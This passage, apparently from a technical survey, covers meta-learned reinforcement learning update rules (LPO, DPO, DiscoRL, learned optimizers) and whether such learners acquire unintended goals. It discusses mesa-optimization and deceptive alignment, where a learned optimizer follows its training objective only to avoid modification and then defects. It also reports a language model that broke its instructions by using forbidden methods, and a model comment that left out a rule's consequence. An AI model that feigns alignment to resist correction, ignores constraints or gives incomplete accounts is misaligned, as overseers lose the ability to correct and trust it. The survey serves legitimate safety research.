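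The computation required limits the approach, since every candidate needs full training runs. The parts of an algorithm also interact. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which evolves components of SAC, PPO and DQN together, notes that reusing data more often can help PPO but harm a simpler policy-gradient method. A search that tests one component at a time can therefore reject changes that would have worked in combination. It isn't clear how code and neural networks compare as forms for a learned rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes a severe lack of comparisons between approaches.

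Update rules written as code are easier to inspect, as CG-FPD illustrates. The instructions to the language model also ruled out imitation learning and the cross-entropy method, a technique that repeatedly samples plans and concentrates on the best ones. Yet CG-FPD refines its plans with the cross-entropy method, and its policy learns by imitating them. The instructions evidently failed as a constraint, but anyone who reads the code can see the violation. A comparable shortcut in Disco103 would be harder to find because it would be spread over about 750,000 numbers.

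Reading the rule's code reveals only part of how an agent will learn. The policy targets in CG-FPD depend on the agent's model of the environment, a neural network that changes throughout training. The code specifies how the rule trains and uses this model, but not what the model will predict. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward for some action, the rule will train the policy to take it.

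## Reading a learned update rule

Anyone who knows Python can follow CG-FPD, but a rule stored as network weights first has to be translated into a readable form. The most complete translation so far is of a mostly hand-written rule in which the outer loop learns only one term.

### An update with one learned term

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched within a family of algorithms for which convergence proofs already existed. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, had shown that many methods for improving a policy, including TRPO and PPO, fit one template. Let π_k be the current policy and A(s, a) the advantage of action a in state s, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice there. The next policy is the π in 𝒩(π_k) that maximizes

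$$\sum_s \beta(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \sum_s \nu(s)\,\mathfrak{D}_{\pi_k}(\pi|s)$$

The first term is higher for policies that choose actions with high advantages. The second contains the drift function 𝔇, which usually penalizes moving far from the current policy. 𝒩(π_k) is the set of policies allowed in the update, and β and ν determine how much each state counts.

A valid drift function meets three conditions:

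- It is never negative.
- It is zero if the new policy equals the current one.
- Its gradient with respect to the new policy is also zero at that point.

With such a function, the return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible value. In outline, the first claim follows from comparing the new policy with the current one. If the policy doesn't change, its average advantage over itself is zero, and so is the penalty. The best available policy must therefore score at least zero. Since the penalty can't be negative, this policy's average advantage can't be negative either, so the return doesn't fall.

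The gradient condition keeps learning from getting stuck. Suppose a policy chooses equally between two actions with advantages of 0.1 and −0.1. Shifting probability δ from the worse action to the better one raises the first term by 0.2δ. If the penalty is 2δ², the best shift is δ = 0.05. If the penalty is |δ|, which has a sharp corner at zero, the penalty for any shift is larger than the gain, so the policy never moves from 50-50.

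Kuba and colleagues prove this for the exact update, in which the agent knows all the advantages, finds the true maximum and gives some weight to every state. Practical algorithms estimate the advantages from samples and take a few gradient steps. The set 𝒩 must also meet conditions, such as including every policy within some small distance of the current one. *SeeUPO* (2026), which uses the framework to analyze the convergence of reinforcement learning algorithms, also makes the guarantee conditional on both the drift function and this set.

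Lu and colleagues replaced the drift function with a small neural network and called the algorithm Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO). For each action, the network takes eight inputs computed from the advantage A and the ratio r of the action's new probability to its old one. The inputs are 1 − r, log r, the squares of both, and each of these four multiplied by A.

All eight inputs are zero when r = 1, meaning the probability hasn't changed. The network has no bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds, so zero inputs produce zero output. A last step subtracts one millionth from the output and replaces any negative result with zero, so the drift can't be negative. The drift is also flat close to r = 1, where the network's output is less than a millionth. All three conditions therefore hold whatever weights the outer loop finds. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning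 Algorithms* (2024), a follow-up, also attributes the guarantee to the inputs and the missing bias terms.

The main version of LPO starts out close to PPO, whose clipping can be written as a drift function:

$$f_{\text{PPO}}(r, A) = \max\big(0,\; [\,r - \text{clip}(r, 1 \pm \epsilon)\,]\,A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, raising r from 1.2 to 1.5 adds 0.3 to both the first term of the objective and the penalty, so the agent gains nothing. The team added PPO's penalty to the network's output before the last step, so the network could have learned to output zero if that penalty had already been the best.

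The outer loop used evolution strategies, which make small random changes to the network's weights, train an agent with each variant, and shift the weights toward the variants whose agents did best. Each variant's score was its agent's return at the end of training, so changes that helped only late in training counted in full, unlike in LPG, which used a window of five updates. The search ran for 672 generations with a population of 32, or about 21,500 variants. All the agents trained on one task, the simulated four-legged "ant".

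### From a plot to a formula

LPO's drift depends on only two quantities, r and A, so a two-dimensional plot can show all of it. For a single action, the update maximizes rA − f(r, A), where f is the drift output by the network. Lu and colleagues plotted the slope of this expression with respect to r. The update raises the action's probability where the slope is positive and lowers it where the slope is negative.

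"Discovered Policy Optimisation" identifies two features of LPO that appeared consistently and contributed most to performance. The first is "rollback". If an action looks bad and its probability has already fallen by more than about ε, LPO pushes the probability back up, whereas PPO only stops pushing it down. This keeps the agent from giving up on an action too early. The second is "cautious optimism". If an action looks good and its probability has risen, LPO keeps pushing it up but with decreasing force, and it stops pushing toward actions with the most extreme estimated advantages, which may be errors.

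Both features spread probability over more actions, which raises the policy's entropy. In ten training runs on the ant, agents trained with LPO kept clearly higher entropy than agents trained with PPO. Developers often add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, but LPO produced higher entropy without one.

The team then wrote a formula with these two features and called it Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

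$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; (r-1)A - \alpha \tanh\frac{(r-1)A}{\alpha}\big) & A \ge 0 \\[4pt] \max\big(0,\; A\log r - \beta \tanh\frac{A\log r}{\beta}\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

with α = 2 and β = 0.6. They proved that it meets all three conditions. Anyone can now calculate what the rule will do without running it. The table gives the push on an action's probability, meaning the slope of rA − f(r, A).

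| Advantage | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.79 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 0.34 | −0.59 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | 2.98 | 0.83 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

PPO with a threshold of 20 percent gives the same numbers, except for zeros at the two lower ratios when the advantage is negative and at the two higher ratios when it is positive. Cautious optimism appears on the right, where at r = 2 an action with an advantage of 3 gets a weaker push than one with an advantage of 1. Rollback appears on the left, where the push reverses direction at a ratio of about 0.56 for an advantage of −1, but at about 0.76 for an advantage of −3. So within one round of updates, DPO lets the agent cut the probability of a very bad-looking action less than that of a mildly bad-looking one.

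DPO matched LPO in the Brax physics simulator, and both beat PPO in most environments, averaged over ten runs each. The team had trained LPO only on the ant and kept all the settings chosen for PPO. They also report transfer to MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They warn that LPO may have adapted to details of Brax's PPO implementation, which its designers had optimized for speed.

The match in performance shows that the two features are enough to explain why LPO outperforms PPO, but DPO doesn't describe LPO exactly. The plots show that LPO also has sharp spikes near r = 1 when an action's probability has moved against its advantage. The team left the spikes out of DPO because adding them didn't improve performance, and they suspect that the spikes are mostly artifacts of how they built the network. That's sensible when designing an algorithm, but an inspector who used DPO to predict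 LPO's updates would get them wrong in that region.

The starting point also affected the form of the learned rule. LPO-Zero, a version trained without PPO's penalty, learned to clip only for negative advantages, had no spikes, and performed much worse. LPO is therefore best understood as an improved PPO, which is partly why people could make sense of it. Lu and colleagues also used few inputs, partly because more would have made the result harder to analyze.

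### What researchers found in Disco57

DiscoRL's meta-network has too many inputs and too much memory to plot completely. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) therefore investigates what the free predictions of agents trained with Disco57 contain and whether the rule uses them.

They first watched the predictions during play. In Ms Pacman, the predictions often became more sharply peaked shortly before a large reward. In Breakout, this tended to happen before the policy began to strongly favor one action, which lowered its entropy.

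To test this more systematically, they trained probes on data from ten Atari games to predict upcoming large rewards and the policy's future entropy. Probes given the free predictions did better than probes given the agent's policy or its value estimates. The free predictions thus capture some information about the near future better than the outputs with a hand-written meaning do. Given the reservoir effect in recurrent agents, running the same probes on an untrained agent would be a useful control.

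The team tested how the rule uses the predictions by changing those at later time steps in the meta-network's input. The targets for earlier steps also changed, so the rule bootstraps, as Oh and colleagues had already found LPG to do.

Finally, they ran ablations on Ms Pacman. When they zeroed the free predictions wherever the rule computes targets for those same predictions, bootstrapping became impossible and the agents scored much lower. When they also zeroed them for the policy targets, scores fell further, so the free predictions directly influence how the policy changes. If they mattered only because learning to predict gives an agent better internal features, the extra ablation should have made little difference. However, the meta-network may never have received zeros in training, so part of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input instead of the missing information. Substituting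 predictions from an unrelated moment would separate these two causes.

The experiments identify some of the information in the predictions and show that the rule uses the predictions, but they don't provide a statement of the rule from which someone could predict its updates. In temporal-difference learning, raising the value of the next state by 1 raises the target by γ, whatever else has happened. In Disco57, the same change might have a large effect after one history and a small one after another, and an observer who knows only that the rule bootstraps can't tell which to expect. If an action leads to a small loss and then a large reward, a person can use DPO's formula and an advantage estimate to work out the push on that action's probability by hand, whereas with Disco57 they would have to run the meta-network.

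Outsiders can't do this with Disco57, because the published weights are for Disco103. They can run Disco103 on any experience, which makes it a good subject for further work. But the outer loop trained it on a larger set of environments, so its predictions may mean something different, and the findings about Disco57 would have to be checked again on Disco103.

### Fitting formulas automatically

Lu and colleagues read their plot by eye. Goldie and colleagues tested whether a computer could do the translation, as part of a comparison of five ways to produce a learned rule:

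- **Black-box training** optimizes the weights of a neural network in the outer loop, as for LPO and LPG.
- **Same-size distillation** trains a new network with the same architecture to reproduce the outputs of the finished one.
- **Smaller distillation** does the same with layers half as wide.
- **Symbolic distillation** searches for a formula that reproduces the finished network's outputs. The search keeps a population of formulas, then mutates and recombines them.
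- **Language-model proposal** asks a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write the rule as code. The model starts from a hand-written algorithm and sees how well each of its proposals trained an agent.

All three kinds of distillation trained on artificially generated inputs, so they needed no further experience. They weren't always quick, and symbolic distillation could take longer than any of the other methods.

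The team applied these methods to LPO, LPG and two learned optimizers. A learned optimizer keeps PPO's objective but replaces the step that turns gradients into weight changes. The simpler one, No Features, receives a weight's value, its current gradient and six running averages of past gradients. The other, OPEN, also receives information such as training progress and the weight's depth in the network. Outer-loop training used the ant, four MinAtar games or, for LPG, grids. Most tests covered ten environments with 16 runs each. The team trained each rule only once because of the compute required, so the results don't show how much luck in the outer loop matters.

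| Rule | Inputs | Symbolic distillation | Language-model proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7, all computed from r and A | About as good as the network | Worse on the training tasks, best on new ones |
| No Features | 8 | Poor | Best by far |
| OPEN without memory | 20 | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | Not attempted | Better than the network on new tasks |
| LPG (has memory) | 19 | Not attempted | Not attempted |

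Symbolic distillation worked for LPO, which people had already managed to read, but failed for rules with more inputs. Each additional input multiplies the number of formulas to search through. Network size doesn't explain the failure, since OPEN has only about 1,000 parameters and LPO's network is about as small. For OPEN, the search tended to produce nearly constant formulas. The one it found after training on the ant task amounts to −0.0004 plus a little random noise. It ignores the direction of the gradient, so an agent using it can't learn anything.

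Memory makes the problem much worse because a formula has no hidden state and would need past inputs as separate variables. An earlier group distilled a recurrent optimizer with one input by giving the formula that input's last 20 values. With LPG's 19 inputs, the same approach requires 380 variables, and OPEN needs even more. Goldie and colleagues considered this infeasible and didn't try it. Distilling DiscoRL's meta-network is even less feasible because it has long prediction vectors and two forms of recurrence.

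The formulas that Goldie and colleagues printed also show that reading a rule can quickly give a reason to expect trouble. The formula for No Features, distilled after training on MinAtar, ends with an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, so its output is never negative and every weight in the agent can move in only one direction. In new environments, this rule produced invalid numbers instead of scores.

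Their formula for LPO after training on MinAtar has a subtler flaw. The team had restricted the search to expressions in log r and r − 1 to make valid drift functions more likely. The formula is zero at r = 1, as required, but its slope there is not zero, and its value can fall as low as −0.86. It therefore violates two of the three conditions, and the convergence proof no longer covers it. For moderate advantages, the slope cancels a little more than half of the initial push on an action's probability. That need not hurt much in practice, and the distilled versions of LPO all performed similarly. The formula for the ant meets all three conditions. Distillation doesn't automatically preserve a guarantee that came from the original network's architecture, but in this case a reader can check the conditions with a little algebra.

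Distilling a learned rule from one network into another doesn't make the rule easier to read, but it sometimes improved its performance. For LPO trained on MinAtar, the same-size copy did better in new environments than the original. The team attributes such gains to the smoothing effect of distillation. A copy that generalizes better than the original must behave differently on unfamiliar experience, so what an inspector finds in one may not hold for the other.

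### Readable rules from a language model

Goldie and colleagues summarized their comparison in a set of ratings. They judged interpretability subjectively and did not test whether people could use the rules to predict anything.

| Method | Additional experience needed | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box training | High | Bad | Best |
| Same-size distillation | None | Bad | Good |
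| Smaller distillation | None | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposal | Low | Good | Medium |

Symbolic distillation gets a medium rating for interpretability because its formulas are full of arbitrary constants. Language-model proposals get the highest rating because the model writes a plain-language explanation alongside each rule.

The proposed rules stayed close to their starting points. For OPEN with memory, the best proposal closely resembled Adam, the standard optimizer the search started from, and attempts to use more of the available inputs made it worse. In a printed conversation about LPO, the model's first drift function caused an error. The corrected version, which was also the best function from the search on the ant, scored 0.975, compared with 0.970 for PPO. The next two proposals scored lower. The method needs a good algorithm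 to start from, so the team didn't apply it to LPG, whose predictions have no hand-written counterpart. It also relied on learning rates tuned separately for each environment, including the test environments.

Staying close to PPO probably explains why the proposed drift functions did so well in new environments. They aren't just PPO with different wording, however. The function for the ant penalizes changes beyond the threshold by the square of the excess:

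$$f(r, A) = \begin{cases} |A|\,(\log r - \epsilon)^2 & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and } \log r > \epsilon \\ |A|\,(-\epsilon - \log r)^2 & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and } \log r < -\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ε = 0.2, it pushes the probability of a bad-looking action back up once the ratio falls below about 0.6. For good-looking actions, the upward push weakens past the threshold but doesn't stop. These behaviors closely resemble rollback and cautious optimism. The model may have rediscovered them, or it may have reproduced them from the literature, where they had appeared three years earlier.

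The function for MinAtar departs from PPO in a more worrying way. It multiplies the advantage by a factor that is never negative, then replaces negative results with zero, so the result is zero whenever the advantage is negative. The rule therefore places no penalty on making an action that looked bad less likely, whereas PPO stops encouraging this after the action's probability drops by 20 percent. The function still meets the three conditions for a valid drift, as would a function that is zero everywhere. The model's comment on this step accurately describes the multiplication and the enforcement of non-negativity, but omits the consequence. The explanations that earned these rules their high rating can help a reader navigate the code, but the reader still has to work out what the code does.

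### Reading a rule's memory

Symbolic distillation has no good way to handle memory, but researchers outside reinforcement learning had already studied the memory of simpler rules directly. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks as optimizers for ordinary problems with a fixed loss. Each network received only the gradient of one parameter at a time and output a change to that parameter. The team trained one optimizer on each of four tasks: linear regression, a standard two-variable test function with a curved valley, a small classification network, and a network of 82,250 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. The learned optimizers achieved a lower average loss over a run, the measure used to train them, than three hand-written optimizers with carefully tuned settings.

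To see what an optimizer does at a given moment, the team held its memory fixed and plotted the parameter change against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. To see how the memory evolves, they searched for fixed points, which are memory states that don't change as long as the gradient stays the same. Near a fixed point, a linear approximation describes the network well, so researchers can use standard mathematics to split its behavior into independent parts that each grow or decay at their own rate.

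These tools revealed several familiar techniques:

- **Momentum.** The optimizers keep a decaying sum of past gradients and continue to move in that direction. In the plot, this shifts the whole line up or down. The rate of decay can be read off the linear approximation. If it is 0.9, for example, a gradient still has about 35 percent of its effect ten steps later. In some optimizers, the rate exactly matched the best hand-tuned value.
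- **Gradient clipping.** The line flattens at both ends, so a very large gradient doesn't cause an equally large change.
- **Learning-rate schedules.** In two of the four optimizers, the memory moves along a set path even if every gradient is zero, and the slope of the line changes along the way. The optimizer thus has a built-in timetable for its step size.
- **Learning-rate adaptation.** Large gradients push the memory into regions where the slope is lower. Hand-written optimizers have a similar feature, but the learned ones achieve it by a different mechanism.

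The digit-recognition optimizer also used different learning rates for different layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, since the optimizer might be responding to something else that varies between layers. They also say they don't fully understand how the mechanisms work together. Their account is more detailed than the one for Disco57 because it includes decay rates and step sizes that readers can compare with those of known algorithms. Unlike DPO, though, it can't be run in place of the optimizer.

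The method can produce a plot only because the optimizer has a single input and a single output, whereas DiscoRL's meta-network has several of each. The search for fixed points doesn't have this restriction, and researchers could try it on the slower of Disco103's two memories, the one that advances once per update. In Luo's experiment on the larger version of Catch, freezing that memory after 400 updates reduced performance only slightly, as one would expect if the memory had settled near a fixed point by then. If it did settle, a linear approximation might describe how the rule changes over the rest of an agent's training, but it would not explain how the meta-network turns a stretch of experience into targets.

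## Failures outside training and the question of learned goals

An agent with a learned rule can earn little reward on an unfamiliar task for two reasons. It may stop learning well, so that more experience no longer improves its behavior, or it may keep learning well but use what it learns to pursue something its designers didn't intend. The reward alone doesn't show which has happened. An agent that has stopped learning is usually just incompetent, whereas an agent that pursues the wrong thing may be very good at it. Failures to learn are well documented, but the case for learned goals rests mostly on argument, plus a few experiments on related problems.

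### Alchemy and the one-way ant

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a video game whose hidden rules change with each game. A game has ten one-minute rounds. In each round, the agent finds three stones and twelve potions on a table. The stones differ in size, color and shape, and are worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Dipping a stone in a potion can change the stone's appearance and value, and the agent scores by dropping stones into a cauldron. The potions' effects and the stones' values make up the game's "chemistry", which stays fixed for all ten rounds. There are 167,424 possible chemistries.

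Some regularities hold in every game. For example, potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so if the red one makes small stones large, the green one makes large stones small. An agent that has learned this in the outer loop can test one potion and infer what the other in its pair does.

Because the game's generator is known, the team could program an "ideal observer" that tracks which chemistries are still possible and searches for the best actions within each round. They also programmed a random heuristic, which dips a stone in random potions until it is worth 15 points, drops it in the cauldron and takes the next one. The two trained agents were IMPALA, which has a recurrent memory, and VMPO, which uses a transformer. A symbolic version of the game replaces the images with a list of features and requires no movement.

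| Player | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| VMPO | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |

After more than four million training games, VMPO had closed less than 8 percent of the gap between the heuristic and the ideal observer. It did no better on the symbolic version after a billion games, so the images and long movements weren't the main problem. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last round than in the first because it had learned the chemistry by then, but VMPO's potion use didn't fall. An ideal observer watching VMPO's games could have worked out the chemistry from the potions it used, but VMPO failed to use that information.

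When the team gave the symbolic agent the list of chemistries that were still possible, its score rose sharply, and with the true chemistry it came close to the ideal observer's. The agent could therefore use information about the chemistry but had not learned to infer it. Adding prediction tasks to its training, such as counting the stones and potions of each kind, brought its score near the ideal without any help during the test. Kuo and colleagues later found something similar when they trained an agent's memory to predict.

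Alchemy tested these agents within their training distribution, because the test games came from the same generator as the training games. The outer loop had failed to produce a rule that infers the chemistry, even for familiar kinds of games. The result is also limited to agents from 2021. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported significant improvements on the symbolic version with an agent that plans during play.

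In 2018, Houthooft and colleagues tested an RL² agent on an unfamiliar task. They trained it to make the simulated ant run forward, and found that it could not then learn to run the opposite way. Alver and Precup attribute this to the agent's belief state, which can't represent a task that training never included. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each task by the likelihood of the evidence, so a task with a prior of zero stays at zero however bad the rewards for running forward become. If every training task rewards the same direction, rewards also give no information about which way to run, so the outer loop never favors an agent that uses them to choose a direction.

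### Newer learners on unfamiliar tasks

More varied training should therefore help, and recent in-context learners support this. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) used tasks in which an ant robot had to move in a target direction or a cheetah robot had to run at a target speed between 0.1 and 3.0. Agents trained on many targets from the lower part of each range and were tested on the rest, where the paper's method consistently beat the others. The paper attributes this to a learned model of the environment, since the robot's physics stays the same whatever the target. However, this comparison doesn't show that the agent learned the new tasks as well as the old ones.

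*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) tested a single policy in a racing simulation on 100 vehicles it had not encountered in training. The policy includes a module that infers a vehicle's properties from recent states and actions. The paper reports state-of-the-art generalization, but still calls unseen environments a critical challenge and says that changes in friction, wind or vehicle dynamics often cause catastrophic failures.

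In both papers, the new tasks differ from the old ones along a dimension that varied in training, and the kind of goal stays the same. An agent that has practiced with many directions has learned that it must find out the direction, but its training doesn't similarly prepare it for a task that rewards, say, standing still. The reversed bandits that Laskin and colleagues used were also very similar to the training tasks.

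*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more optimistic. It calls in-context learners' generalization to unfamiliar tasks remarkable, but adds that researchers have overlooked whether this generalization is safe. The concern is reasonable, because a learner that remains capable in new situations can also use that capability to pursue the wrong goal.

### Base objective and mesa-objective

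*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of how a trained system could acquire a goal of its own. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its effects. A bottle cap was optimized by its designer to keep water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

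Training is itself a search, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and what it maximizes the base objective. If the trained network also searches for actions or plans, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below"), and the objective of its search is the mesa-objective. For a memory-based learner like RL², the base optimizer is the outer loop and the base objective is the expected return over training tasks. In the paper's notation, where θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy,

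$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

The base objective scores weights only by the policy they produce, so any mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior in training receive the same score. After training, the base objective no longer plays a part, and the agent's actions depend only on the mesa-objective.

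This framework applies less directly to learned update rules. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which developers deliberately train a system to optimize other systems. Rules such as DiscoRL's fall under meta-optimization. Of the existing research, they thought RL² and the similar work by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues came closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

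They also give a simple model of why varied tasks might favor internal search. Suppose the base optimizer has a total of P units of optimization to spend, and the environment has N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do x units of search for itself costs f(x). The base optimizer has to divide the rest among all N situations, whereas the network can apply its x units in full to whichever one it is in. Each situation therefore receives

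$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and the network's own search supplies about 5 percent of the total of 102.5. With 40 situations, the best x is 20, and the search supplies 57 percent of the total of 35. Meta-reinforcement learning trains on many tasks by design, so if the model is right, it is a likely place for search to appear. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that the situations share no useful policy, whereas developers look for training tasks that do.

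One reason the two objectives could differ is that the training data may not distinguish between them. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then put in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to whatever is red. Another reason is that a stand-in for the base objective can be easier to compute. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but made them dislike pain. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. In the discussion of Botvinick's work described below, one commenter objected that evolution changes a population under different update rules from those of deep learning, so conclusions about one may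 not apply to the other.

Another of their cases matters especially for agents that keep learning. A cleaning robot might aim to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and clean well only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. If it learned the truth after deployment, it would stop cleaning. This knowledge would make its behavior worse from the designers' point of view, even though its objective had not changed.

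The most serious possibility in the paper is deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer that understood it was in training might follow the base objective only to keep its own objective from being modified, then stop once it believed that threat had passed. This would require an agent that models its own training and has goals that extend beyond the next weight update, far beyond anything observed in RL². Hubinger and colleagues describe their analysis of how this might develop as speculative, and they wrote in 2019 that systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

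### When a cue and the reward agree

A variation on the two-armed bandit shows that ordinary training may reveal little about what guides an agent's choices. As before, one arm pays off 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, and the agent has 100 pulls. This time a light shines above one arm, and in every training task that arm is the better one.

One agent might always pull the lit arm, while a second starts with the lit arm but switches if the rewards suggest that the unlit arm is better by more than chance would explain. Both collect about 75 rewards per task in training. If a test puts the light above the worse arm, the first agent collects about 25, while the second soon switches and collects far more.

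If the light is always right in training, the first agent, which ignores rewards, is Bayes-optimal for those tasks and not a mistake. No run of failures can outweigh a cue that has never been wrong in training, just as no run of bad rewards could turn the ant around.

The result changes if the light sometimes marks the worse arm during training. If it does so in 1 percent of tasks, the odds that the lit arm is better start at 99 to 1, and each failure on that arm divides them by three. The Bayes-optimal agent switches once failures outnumber successes by five, which takes about ten pulls on average when the light is wrong. If the light is wrong in only one task in 10,000, the difference has to reach nine, which takes about 18 pulls. So in theory, even very rare conflicts between the light and the reward in training produce an agent that can learn from reward when the light is wrong.

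In practice, the outer loop may not find that agent. If 1 percent of tasks contain a conflict, and switching earns about 45 extra rewards in each of those tasks, then switching adds less than half a reward to an average of about 75 per task. Training noise can easily hide a difference this small. Developers who want the agent to follow reward should therefore include conflicts in training much more often than they expect them to occur.

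The test with the misplaced light shows which signal an agent follows, but not whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer, because an agent can pull the lit arm by reflex, without any search. To detect a goal, an experimenter could add a switch that moves the light and make the lit arm hard to reach. An agent that plans to be at the lit arm would use the switch if it had some way to learn what the switch does, while the reflex would be useless. Similarly, if the ant keeps running forward when the reward favors the other direction, it may have failed to learn, or it may be competently pursuing forward movement. An obstacle that it has to go around would help separate these explanations.

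### The dispute over Botvinick's account

In 2020, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, started a dispute about whether memory-based learners are already mesa-optimizers. It summarizes an interview with Matthew Botvinick, then DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a co-author of *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. Botvinick said his group had trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks and found, apparently to their surprise, that a second learning algorithm had emerged in the networks' activity. According to the post, the group concluded that this happens whenever a system has a memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and its inputs come from a series of similar tasks.

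The post's author called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it. According to a later edit, some commenters disagreed, including Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper.

Shah objected that the result follows from basic theory. If an agent can't see which arm is better, a good policy has to depend on what the agent has observed so far, and such a policy will look like learning. Anyone who knew the theory would have predicted the result, so it should not have changed their view of how likely mesa-optimization is. Shah did not object to the term "learning algorithm" and considered it reasonable to describe the network either as conditioning on its observations or as having given rise to a separate learning algorithm.

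Other commenters argued about what the networks compute. One wrote that the findings give no evidence about the models' internal structure and so hardly bear on mesa-optimization. Another suggested that a simple heuristic would suffice, such as usually picking the image that recently brought the most reward. A third replied that the networks do more, because their memory tracks the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution, and cited Ortega and colleagues, among others.

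That reply is a good answer to the heuristic, but it doesn't show that the agent searches. In the linked bandit, an agent can choose arm 1 whenever *d*, its running count of the evidence, is positive. This agent is Bayes-optimal and has a belief state, yet it never compares plans. In the two-stage task from neuroscience, the trained network behaved as if it looked ahead, but its choices don't require search either. A table with four entries produces the same choices by repeating the last action after a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, and otherwise switching.

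Calling the learning spontaneous is also only partly right. Nobody programmed the algorithm, but the training setup was much like the one Duan and colleagues built specifically to produce a fast learner. On the evidence available in 2020, the critics had the stronger case.

Evidence from inside the network could settle whether a particular agent is a mesa-optimizer. Researchers would need to find activity that represents the predicted outcomes of actions the agent is considering, including ones it doesn't take. They could then change one of these predictions and check whether the agent's choice changes accordingly. They would also need to find where the network represents the agent's goal, replace it with a different goal, and see whether the agent pursues the new one competently in situations where training never rewarded doing so. An agent that only stores a table of good responses would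 fail this second test.

To evaluate the post's broader claim, that training tends strongly toward mesa-optimization, someone would have to run such tests on many networks, including networks trained on tasks that simpler rules can solve, and count how often search appears. The closest existing work is Fang and Rajan's, which found little sign of planning at the moment of choice but could not rule out earlier planning.

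### How an outer loop can undo a short-sighted design

Developers may try to limit what an agent pursues by making it myopic, which means setting the discount factor to 0 so that it is trained to maximize only immediate reward. A myopic agent has no incentive to change its environment for later benefit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that adding an outer loop can undo this restriction.

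Krueger and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems like news recommenders. If developers score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so they're easier to predict. They call a change that a system causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". They call the incentive to cause it "hidden" if the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist.

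They tested this in a very small environment where an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The table shows the reward for each combination of previous and current actions.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. A truly myopic agent should still defect, because defecting always gives the higher immediate reward. An agent passes the test if it defects.

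The inner loop was REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, and agents trained with it alone almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop. It trains many agents in parallel and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, including their weights. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, although neither the rewards nor the discount factor had changed.

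This can happen because the outer loop ranks agents by their reward on the last step of each interval. As the table shows, a habitual cooperator receives 0 on that step and a habitual defector −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperators. The inner loop keeps pushing each agent toward defecting, but frequent selection from a large population can outweigh this pressure. Shorter intervals and larger populations made cooperation more common, as the team had expected.

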